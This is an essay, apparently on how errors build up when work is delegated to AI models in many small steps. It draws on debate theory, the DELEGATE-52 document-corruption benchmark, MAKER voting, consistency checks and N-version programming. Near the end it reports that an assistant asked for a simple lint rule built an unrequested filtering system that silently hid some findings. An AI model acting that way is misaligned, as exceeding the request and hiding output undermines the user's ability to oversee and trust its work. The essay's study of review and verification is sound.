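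Later theory suggests that the need for stability is hard to avoid. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob wins at once if he can show that Alice's split is too fragile. For example, she loses if she claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, because a single wrong paper would reverse the majority. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion. If Alice's answer is false, his chance of ending at a false subclaim after *d* rounds is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64, so 300 repetitions would miss a false answer less than 1% of the time. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each individual question. The researchers also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask people for judgements and has no access to how they reach them.

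These results assume that the person's judgements are correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels lead to roughly *k* extra mistakes. In debate, for any fixed number *d* above one, there are problems where a learner would make only *d* mistakes with a perfect judge but must make a multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes after *k* wrong verdicts. Even a low rate of wrong verdicts can therefore cause disproportionately many mistakes, which counts against premise B as well as A.

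### Random checks and the PCP theorem

A team that cannot find the wrong step could check steps at random. If one step in a 1,000-step project is false, 20 random checks have a 2% chance of finding it, and the team would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search in this way, or robust enough that only many wrong steps could overturn it. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

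Formal proofs can get around this limit. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), proved in the early 1990s, shows that any formal proof can be rewritten in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a few symbols in randomly chosen places. The number of symbols read stays the same however long the proof is. A correct proof passes every check, while any supposed proof of a false claim fails at least half of them. The chance that a false claim passes twenty independent checks is therefore at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

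The rewriting spreads each piece of information across the whole text. As a simplified example, suppose the proof contains two numbers, *a* and *b*. Instead of writing them down, the author writes the value of *a* + *bx* for every *x* from 1 to 1,000. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so an error in either number changes at least 999 of the 1,000 values. The checker must also confirm that the values lie on a line and that *a* and *b* obey the rules of proof. Doing this by reading only a few symbols is much of what makes the theorem difficult.

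Ordinary writing has no such encoding. A misread study on page 40 of a safety assessment doesn't change the other pages, so a reviewer who samples only those pages sees nothing wrong. Nobody can rewrite the assessment in the longer form either, because the method needs exact rules for what counts as a correct step. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that classical proof systems assume a computation stated in precise mathematical terms and do not carry over to one that consults human judgement or the web. Whether a paragraph represents a study fairly is a matter of judgement that nobody has stated in such terms.

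Code is closer to mathematics, and people already use short proofs that a program ran correctly. But such a proof shows only that the output is what the program produces. The billing program's $0.00 invoice would pass, because the program ran as written. If someone states what the program should do, a proof assistant can check that it does so, but it checks every step rather than a sample.

Redundancy can partly replace the missing encoding. Chen and colleagues show that spot checks work when a conclusion would survive a small share of wrong answers, and they suggest achieving this by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If a conclusion can be wrong only when at least 10% of the answers are wrong, then 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding a wrong answer whenever the conclusion is wrong. The method fails for conclusions that depend on every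 answer, since the checker would have to verify them all. It also requires the extra answers to be independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces are independent.

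## Small errors carried from one step to the next

Reviewers let some wrong steps through, and premise B is that these few do little damage. Whether that is true depends on how many wrong steps end up in a project and what happens to them later. The number is easier to estimate.

### The chance that no error gets through

Let *e* be the error rate, the share of steps that the AI gets wrong, and *f* the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong steps that review lets through. A step then has a chance of *e* × *f* of being both wrong and accepted. If errors in different steps are independent, and people replace every rejected step with a correct one, the chance that *n* steps contain no accepted error is

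(1 − *e* × *f*)^*n*.

Suppose a project has 200 steps and the AI gets 2% of them wrong. Without review, *f*, the fraction of errors that remain after review, is 1, and the chance that the project has no errors is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If review catches 80% of the errors, *f* is 0.2 and the chance rises to 0.996^200, or about 45%. Review cuts the average number of wrong steps from four to 0.8, but the project still contains at least one more often than not. For a 95% chance of no errors, the reviewer would have to catch 98.7% of them, or 99.7% if the project had 1,000 steps. The replacement for a rejected step can also be wrong, but with these numbers that only lowers the 45% to about 44%.

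Splitting the work into smaller steps does not help by itself. If 400 steps replace the 200 and each is half as likely to be wrong, the chance of an error-free project without review is still about 2%. Shorter steps help if the AI makes fewer mistakes in total or if reviewers catch a larger share of them, as advocates of short tasks expect.

### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a version of this problem, in which an author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one. The author knows that readers found mistakes in earlier books, and so believes that this one contains some too. Each belief is reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

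Someone who signs off 200 steps is in the same position. Suppose the reviewer accepts anything that is at least 99% likely to be correct. In the example with review, each accepted step is about 99.6% likely to be correct and so meets the standard, but the chance that all 200 are correct is only 45%. Some philosophers conclude that a person can rationally believe many things one at a time without believing that all of them are true. Others would stop talking about belief here and use only probabilities. On either view, a reviewer may have good reason to accept each step but not the whole.

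The 45% figure assumes that errors are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that all 200 steps are correct could be anywhere from 20% to 99.6%. It is 20% if no project has more than one wrong step, in which case 80% of projects have exactly one. It is 99.6% if all the wrong steps fall in the same 0.4% of projects, where every step is wrong. A project with no wrong steps can still fail the way the billing program did, because the formula counts a step as wrong only if it doesn't meet its own request.

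### What becomes of an accepted error

Later work sometimes exposes a mistake that review missed. A function that returns text instead of a number may cause a crash as soon as another function calls it. If later steps expose half of the accepted errors and somebody fixes them, the 200-step project's chance of finishing without errors rises from 45% to 67%.

A mistake can also survive because later steps are consistent with it. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, give the example of an AI-written proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof writes the numbers as 2*k* and 2*j* and then claims that 2*k* + 2*j* = 2(*k* + *j* + 1), which is too large by 2. The last line is that the sum is even because *k* + *j* + 1 is a whole number. That follows from the line before it, so a reviewer judging it alone would have no reason to object. Testing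 the conclusion on actual numbers wouldn't expose the slip either, because the conclusion is true. A check that reworks several lines together would catch the error whenever they include the bad line. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik work out when a network of such checks can determine whether every step is correct, but they assume that any verdict a check returns is right. They leave confident mistakes and correlated failures to later work, so the theory fits proof checkers better than people or language models acting as reviewers.

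When each step builds on the one before, an error can affect every step after it. In a 200-step project of this kind, with the same 2% error rate and review that catches 80% of errors, only 0.4% of steps contain an uncaught error, but on average about 31% of steps either contain one or come after one. Few real projects are a single chain, and a mistake in a footnote may affect nothing else. But a mistake in cleaning the data of a medical study, such as dropping every patient who missed an appointment, affects every analysis that uses the data, even though each analysis may do exactly what was asked. So premise B depends less on how large an error looks than on how much of the project uses the step that contains it.

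Correlated errors change the result again. Suppose the 200 steps fall into ten groups of 20, and the steps in a group are either all correct or all wrong because they share one misunderstanding, such as a misread column heading. If each group has the same 0.4% chance of being wrong, the project is free of errors about 96% of the time. The average number of wrong steps is still 0.8, but errors come 20 at a time.

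The reviewer's misses can be correlated too. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors might catch every obvious mistake and none of the subtle ones. A second, equally good reviewer would cut the false acceptance rate from 20% to 4% if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but the rate stays at 20% if both miss the same subtle mistakes.

### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, April 2026) tests how much damage uncorrected errors do by having AI models edit the same documents over and over. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

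Marking every edit by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers paired each task with its inverse. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original. Each instruction goes to the model in a new session, so it has no access to earlier versions of the document. A program then compares the result with the original using rules written for that kind of document. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions.

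The researchers tested 19 models, which had lost half of the content on average after 20 interactions. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about 25%. The table gives scores for those three and two others, where 100 means that nothing changed. The last column gives the score each model would have finished with if it had lost the same share of the document in every round trip as in its first.

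| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 | At a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |

At the constant rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score 0.968^10, or about 72 out of 100, after ten round trips, but it did noticeably better. One likely reason is that some documents lose more than others. If half of them lost nothing and the other half lost 6.4% in each round trip, the average score would be 96.8 after the first trip and about 76 after the tenth. Another reason is that most sets of documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the models repeated some pairs, and repeated edits do less harm. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating one pair ten times, against 66.9 when the pairs varied. Losses slowed in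 longer runs but didn't stop, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60 after 100 interactions.

The table also shows that a good start is weak evidence of how well a model will do later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after twenty. A developer who carefully checks only the first few edits could easily trust the wrong model.

In individual runs the decline came in jumps, although averages make it look gradual. A model would reproduce a document almost perfectly for several round trips, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Drops of at least 10 points account for 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses, though 62% of its runs had no such drop. This is strong evidence against premise B, because a few errors caused most of the loss.

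But no person reviewed the edits, so the scores show what happens when *f* is 1. Someone comparing the document before and after might have caught many of the errors behind the large drops, depending partly on the type of error. Laban and colleagues point out that a deletion may be easier to notice, because the document shrinks, while changed content takes careful reading to find. Deletions caused 70–73% of the losses for two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The better models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were hard to see.

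The benchmark gives some support for keeping requests short. The researchers labelled each edit with the operations it needed, such as sorting or merging. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0 on edits with one operation and 82.6 on edits with five. But if the model did five one-operation edits in a row and kept 94% each time, it would end up with 0.94^5, or about 73%, which is worse than doing all five at once. The comparison is rough, since the simple edits were not pieces of the complicated ones, but it suggests that splitting up a task helps only if somebody catches the mistakes between steps.

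Scores for other kinds of work could be quite different. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. The method covers only edits a model can undo and measures whether content survives, so a poor edit that is easy to reverse still scores well. Laban told IT Brew (*Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*) that the benchmark was meant to stress-test failures that build up over many edits, and that its scores "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction".

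In IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on*, company engineer Mihai Criveti was not surprised by Laban and colleagues' results and said that many models begin to struggle at about 10,000 tokens (word fragments). Laban and colleagues had given the models 3,000 to 5,000 tokens of document plus 8,000 to 12,000 of related but unneeded material. Removing the extra material raised GPT-5.4's final score only from 71.5 to 77.8. Document length mattered more. In a test on five fields without the extra material, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 with documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of 10,000. Giving a model less to handle at once clearly helps, though even the shortest documents lost almost a tenth of their content.

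In the blog post *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, software developer Danjou argues that human reviewers miss rare, severe errors among normal-looking output. He recommends the automatic checks that programmers already use on one another's work. These would suit code and accounts, where a program can confirm that the totals still agree, but would help less with a report or a short story.

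There seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for the stronger models released since spring 2026. They may well do better, as GPT-4o scored 14.7 and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5.

### A million steps without an error

The opposing case is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025 by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1).

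For each move, the researchers' system, MAKER, prompted a new copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, with the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The copy returned the next move and the new position. MAKER sent the same prompt to more copies, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because preliminary tests had shown that these were often wrong. With *k* = 3, the system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

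If each copy is right with probability *p*, and the wrong copies all give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer *k* votes ahead, swapping its right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The swapped sequence is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the original. Every winning sequence has a counterpart like this, so the odds against a wrong result are (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to 1.

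If a model gets one move in a hundred wrong (*p* = 0.99), a vote with *k* = 3 goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, and the chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is only about 34%. With *k* = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves and the chance rises to 99%, because each extra vote in the margin divides the error rate by 99. GPT-4.1-mini had a lower error rate, on the order of one in a thousand for answers of normal length. At exactly one in a thousand, *k* = 3 gives about a 99.9% chance of finishing without a mistake.

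This method depends on short steps. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would produce a correct list of 1,000 moves only about four times in 100,000 attempts, so the votes would almost never agree. By the researchers' cost formula, asking for 1,000 moves at a time at that error rate would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one at a time. This is an argument for small tasks, since copies of a model can check one another cheaply when each answer is short.

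Few projects resemble the Towers of Hanoi, though. The researchers gave MAKER a correct plan by instructing each copy to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. If every copy follows this rule, the puzzle is solved, so premise C holds from the start. A developer writing a billing program isn't given such a plan. If the developer had put the rounding request to a vote, the copies would have agreed on code that rounds each item correctly, and the $49 would still have disappeared. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had the models split up multiplication problems themselves and vote on each split. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers, but there are well-known ways to divide up multiplication.

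The errors also have to be mostly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full run, one move needed 18 votes before the right answer won, because some copies mistook the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one on top. If more than half of the copies had made that mistake, extra votes would have made the right answer less likely to win. With *p* = 0.4, it wins 23% of the time at *k* = 3 and 2% at *k* = 10. The researchers suggest rewording the question between votes so that a quirk in one phrasing doesn't mislead every copy, but that cannot help if the model has misunderstood the subject.

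MAKER counted two answers as agreeing only if they were identical. That works for the positions of 20 disks but hardly ever for paragraphs, because two good versions rarely share their wording. The researchers suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Laban and colleagues tried something similar when they asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well edited documents matched the originals. On the harder cases, where the two documents were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the benchmark's own scores. The AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because those documents looked much like the originals.

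## Steps that rest on conflicting assumptions, and checks that compare them

A project can also go wrong when nobody has accepted a wrong step. Every request leaves out details that the AI has to fill in, such as which unit a number is in, which time zone a date refers to, or whether an "active customer" is someone who has logged in this month or someone who has paid. Two steps rest on *conflicting assumptions* if each is correct under its own reading of the request but no single reading makes both correct. Suppose a sales report ends each day at midnight in London and a refunds report ends it at midnight in New York. Both may be accurate, but subtracting refunds from sales gives the wrong figure for the day, because a refund made at 2 a.m. in London belongs to the previous day in New York.

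Finding such a conflict takes a *consistency check*, which compares two or more outputs that must agree if all of them are correct.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, on 23 September 1999 as it was going into orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a mix-up over units. The spacecraft steadied itself with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to shed the momentum the wheels had built up. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to work out the spacecraft's path. The program wrote the figures in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software read them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so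 the software underestimated every push by that factor.

Eight days before arrival, the team made a course correction that should have brought the spacecraft to within 226 km of the planet's surface. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before the engine fired it fell to 110 km. The lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive was 80 km. When the navigators redid the calculation with the right units, they got 57 km.

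Strictly speaking, one of the steps was defective, because the file's written specification required newton-seconds and the ground program didn't follow it. But anyone who judged the program only against a request for the size of each push would have found its figures correct.

The project had several chances to find the error by comparing outputs. The spacecraft's own software did the same calculation in metric units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. NASA's investigators thought that an early comparison of those results with the tracking data might have exposed the problem. In April 1999, within a week of starting to use the files, the navigators noticed that something was wrong. But their tracking could measure movement only along the line between the Earth and the spacecraft, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that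 line, so most of the error was invisible. Later they calculated the path in three ways, and one method consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than the others did. Nobody had the job of finding out which answer was right, and nobody resolved the disagreement. The team discussed the conflicts by email instead of filing them in the project's formal system for reporting problems. An official statement carried by SpaceNews blamed the loss on the "checks and balances in our processes" and not on the original error.

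### Consistent in pairs but not together

Comparing outputs two at a time can miss a conflict altogether. Suppose an AI model has written three parts of a plan for replacing a company's database, each in answer to a separate request:

- Copy the records before closing the old system, so that nothing is lost.
- Close the old system before the auditors inspect it, so that nothing changes during the inspection.
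- Have the auditors inspect the records before anyone copies them, so that mistakes don't spread.

Each instruction is sensible, and the company could follow any two. For example, it could close the system, inspect the records and then copy them, which satisfies the last two. It can't follow all three, because copying would have to come before itself. The same can happen with 50 instructions that form a circle, where any 49 are compatible. So checking every group of any fixed size, whether two, three or ten, can't guarantee that the whole set is consistent.

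### Majorities that contradict themselves

A team could ask several reviewers to vote on each output, hoping that a majority will be steadier than one person. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that voting can create a contradiction that none of the voters believes. In their first example, from legal scholarship, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it.

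| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly. But if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each condition gets two of the three votes, yet all three employees vote against the purchase because each doubts a different condition. Similarly, two of three reviewers could approve each of a research paper's three analyses while all three reviewers think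 its conclusion is wrong.

Decisions made at different times can conflict, just as the decisions of different voters can. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently choose. A developer who accepts steps over several months may be in a similar position, because they judged each step by their understanding of the project that day.

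List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can avoid the problem entirely if it accepts any combination of individually consistent opinions, counts every voter equally, and treats every question alike. A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these conditions or by leaving some questions undecided. For example, it can let one person decide, or vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows from them.

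Another way to avoid contradictions is to require a very large majority. If a group votes on *k* statements and accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters support, the accepted statements cannot contradict one another. Fewer than one voter in *k* rejects any given accepted statement, so even if every rejection comes from a different person, at least one voter accepts all the accepted statements, and that voter's opinions are consistent. With three statements, the threshold is more than two-thirds, so three reviewers would have to be unanimous. With 200 statements, it is more than 99.5%, and a group using it would probably leave many statements undecided.

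Voting on the premises amounts to trusting the accepted steps, while voting on the conclusion amounts to judging the finished project. List and Pettit don't think logic favours either method. If a group accepts the steps but rejects the result, it may have misjudged the result or may need to reopen a step.

### Recomputing, reversing and asking related questions

One way to compare outputs is to recompute a result by a method that skips the intermediate steps. For the billing program, a developer could add up the exact charges in the customer's usage records and compare the $49 total with the invoice's $0. The new method must not reuse the step it is meant to test. If the developer started from the rounded line items, both totals would be $0.

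They can also reverse the work and see whether they get back what they started with. A company that has an AI model translate a German contract into English can have the English version translated back into German in a new session and compare the result with the original. DELEGATE-52 used this method to measure damage to documents. The method misses mistakes that cancel out. If a program uses the factor 4.54 instead of 4.45 to convert pounds of force to newtons and back, it returns every number unchanged.

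A third method is to ask questions whose answers must be consistent under the rules of logic or probability. A chess program should give a position the same value after someone swaps the colours of the pieces, flips the board and gives the move to the other side. Similarly, suppose a model forecasts a 50% chance that a law passes, a 50% chance that the courts uphold it if it passes, and a 40% chance that it both passes and survives in court. The first two forecasts imply a 25% chance that it does both, so the three can't all be right.

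One way to measure the conflict is to imagine someone betting at the model's own odds. The bettor makes three trades:

- sells, for $0.40, a ticket that pays $1 if the law passes and survives
- buys, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if the law survives, with a refund if it never passes
- buys, for $0.25, a ticket that pays $0.50 if the law passes

If the law passes and survives, the bettor loses $0.60 on the first ticket and gains $0.50 and $0.25 on the other two. If it passes and the courts strike it down, the bettor gains $0.40, loses $0.50 and gains $0.25. If it never passes, the bettor gains $0.40 and loses $0.25. The profit is $0.15 in every case, which is the gap between 40% and 25%, and it would have been zero if the forecasts had been consistent.

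*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) works out a version of this bet in which a scoring rule determines the payments. The bettor chooses three probabilities that do fit together and that make the profit the same whatever happens. For the law, the paper's formulas give about 55%, 59% and 32%. This check can be run without waiting to find out what happens to the law, but it tests only whether the forecasts fit together. A model that gave 90%, 90% and 81% would pass, even if the law had no chance.

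### Searching a whole project for contradictions

These methods work on outputs that someone already suspects are related. A project can also contain conflicts where nobody thought to look, and finding them all by brute force is expensive. A project with 200 outputs has

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs

and 1,313,400 groups of three. An AI model could read 19,900 pairs in a reasonable time, but it would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly reported a conflict in only 1% of the pairs, a person would have 199 imaginary contradictions to investigate, mixed in with however many real ones there were.

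The actual rate can be far higher than 1%. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three AI models correct programs and asked whether each one met its written description. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4o accepted 52% of the correct programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78%. Also asking for an explanation and a fix made the results worse, with GPT-4o accepting only 11%. Jin and Chen's explanation is that a model asked to propose a fix starts to assume that something needs fixing.

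Results improved when the model summarised what the description required and what the code did separately, then compared the two summaries point by point. On HumanEval, the share of correct programs approved rose to 85% for GPT-4o and 74% for Gemini, but stayed at 78% for Claude. On another set of problems, Gemini did slightly worse this way than with the plain question. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms. The scores also count only correct programs, so a model that approved everything would get 100%. Still, it makes sense that a conflict is easier to see once someone has written down what each side assumes.

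A team can do that once for the whole project by keeping a *register of assumptions*, a shared list that settles each question that steps might answer differently. An entry might read "money: exact dollars, rounded only on the invoice total" or "dates: London time". The team gives the register to the AI with every request and compares each new output with the register, so 200 outputs need 200 comparisons instead of the 19,900 needed to compare every pair.

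A register also deals with conflicts that don't show up when outputs are compared in pairs. If it sets the order of work on the database as copy, close, inspect, the instruction to inspect before copying conflicts with it directly. In general, if every output fits one consistent set of readings, no group of outputs of any size can conflict over those readings.

The register covers only the assumptions someone has noticed, and some are easy to miss. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for three distinct elements of a list that add up to zero. "Distinct" could mean three different positions in the list or three different values, so a list of three zeros has a solution under the first reading but not the second. A programmer could easily pick one reading without realising there was a choice.

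People also have to follow the register. The file specification for Mars Climate Orbiter was in effect a register entry, and it gave the right unit, but NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program against it from end to end. They recommended that the team running Mars Polar Lander, which was then on its way to Mars, audit all data passing between the two groups against the written specifications.

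### Independent versions that fail together

The most thorough comparison is to have someone produce the whole output again from scratch. When the output is a program, engineers call this *N-version programming*. Several programmers write the program separately from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The idea dates from 1978, but it interested mainly the builders of safety-critical systems because each extra version costs about as much as the first. AI models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again.

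Comparing versions works best if they fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a large test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to rid of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

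Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times, a figure derived from the researchers' test statistic. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the inputs eight programs failed at once.

Using several versions would still have helped. By the published counts, a program picked at random failed on about 702 of the million inputs. In a random group of three, at least two failed together on only about 37. If the programs had failed independently, that number would have been about one. So voting among three versions would have removed roughly 95% of the failures, but a wrong majority was more than 30 times as likely as an engineer who assumed independence would have calculated.

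The students made some of the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the other two points seen from any one of them are in either the same direction or opposite directions, and more than one student forgot the opposite case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer stores numbers with limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused either mistake. About half of the faults they found appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults they had examined so far all appeared in programs from both universities.

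Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The original paper covers one problem and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and in it they said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that the method should never be used. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar view by a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They held that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak for engineers to assume it.

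### When AI models agree on a wrong answer

AI models seem much more prone to shared errors. Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write up to 30 programs for each of a set of recent programming-contest problems, and grouped the programs that behaved the same way. In 52% of cases the largest group was wrong. In many of those cases the model never solved the problem, but even where at least one program was correct, a wrong group was larger than every correct one in 12% of cases.

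A short calculation shows what agreement is worth in such cases. If a model gives the correct program with probability *π*c, and each kind of program *i*, right or wrong, with probability *π*ᵢ, then the chance that two independently written programs are correct, given that they agree, is

*π*c² / Σ *π*ᵢ².

On one problem, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time and made one particular mistake 23% of the time. If two of its programs agree, the chance that they are right is at most 0.07² / (0.07² + 0.23²), or about 8%, compared with 7% for a single program. Rewording the question between votes, as MAKER's designers suggested, doesn't help much. When Dai and colleagues translated the problems into Chinese and compared the solutions, the models mostly repeated their errors.

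As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose *semantic triangulation*, which compares answers to two different questions that have a fixed relationship. If the original task is to print data in some format, the second might be to read that format back in, which takes a different algorithm. The two programs pass if they undo each other. A common mistake in the first program then matches only one particular mistake in the second, which may be rare. Suppose GPT-4o also solves the reversed version of the problem above 7% of the time, and makes the matching mistake only 1% of the time. If no other mistakes match, two programs that pass are right with probability 0.07² / (0.07² + 0.23 × 0.01), or about 68%.

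Many tasks have no exact reverse. Squaring a number turns both 2 and −2 into 4, so the reversed program has to return every input that could have produced the output. A task may also have several acceptable answers, so two programs can give different answers and both be right. For these tasks, the researchers have the model write a program that lists all the acceptable answers, check that program against the reversed one, and then use the list to test ordinary solutions. On the problem where GPT-4o was right only 7% of the time, this method picked out a correct program and rejected the common mistake.

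Across the three models, programs that passed these checks were correct more often than programs that satisfied a condition written by the AI itself, by 14 to 17 percentage points depending on the type of check. The checks used 4.9 times as many tokens as simple voting and took 2.5 times as long. If no programs matched, the system chose none, which is useful when the model can't solve the problem.

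Some shared errors remained. About a third of the system's wrong decisions were acceptances of incorrect programs, and half of these happened because the same error appeared in both tasks. Often the model had solved the reversed problem by writing its original solution again and running it on one candidate after another, so any mistake in the original was also in the check. Most of the other wrong acceptances came from test inputs that didn't cover enough cases.

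The method also treats a program as a function that turns an input into an output, which suits contest problems and single components of larger systems. Dai and colleagues leave for future work projects that store data and respond to users over time, where the result of one request can depend on all the earlier ones.

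## Software designs that no single request chose

A project's outputs can all be consistent with one another and still form a program that is hard to change. A program's *architecture* is its division into parts and the rules for how those parts depend on one another. Every program has one, even if nobody planned it, because each new piece of code has to go somewhere.

A feature request usually describes what the program should do but not where the code belongs. An AI agent tends to put the code in the nearest place that works, and on the next request it is likely to copy the pattern it finds there. After fifty requests, the design may depend mostly on the order of the requests. The product with three different empty screens probably got them this way.

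*Context Before Code* (2026), an account of building two systems with AI, reports that vague prompts often led to "locally correct but structurally incomplete" code. In the early prototypes, the rest of the program had to wait while slow AI tasks ran, and the paper concludes that structural questions like this one need an answer early on. Sometimes the agent adds a design that nobody requested. In Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift*, a designer of developer tools describes asking for a simple lint rule, an automatic check for one kind of mistake in code. The assistant built a filtering system around the rule that silently hid some of the findings, and the designer noticed only because an unfamiliar name scrolled past.

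### Small decisions that settle a large one

The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). His example, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), is a railway line to Ithaca, New York. In the 1950s the train was the only way to reach the town reliably in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line earned too little, and the railway closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers. They had only ever decided how to make individual journeys, and nobody had asked them whether the town should keep its trains. Kahn argued that the market delivers the sum of customers' separate choices, which those same customers might have voted against.

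One person can make every small decision in a software project without ever choosing its overall design. Meir Lehman gave a reason to expect this in a 1980 paper on the laws of software evolution. A program that people rely on has to keep changing as their needs change, and its structure gets worse with each change unless somebody does extra work to maintain it. A request for a new feature rarely includes that work, since only later requests benefit from it.

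### A code-search tool in five requests

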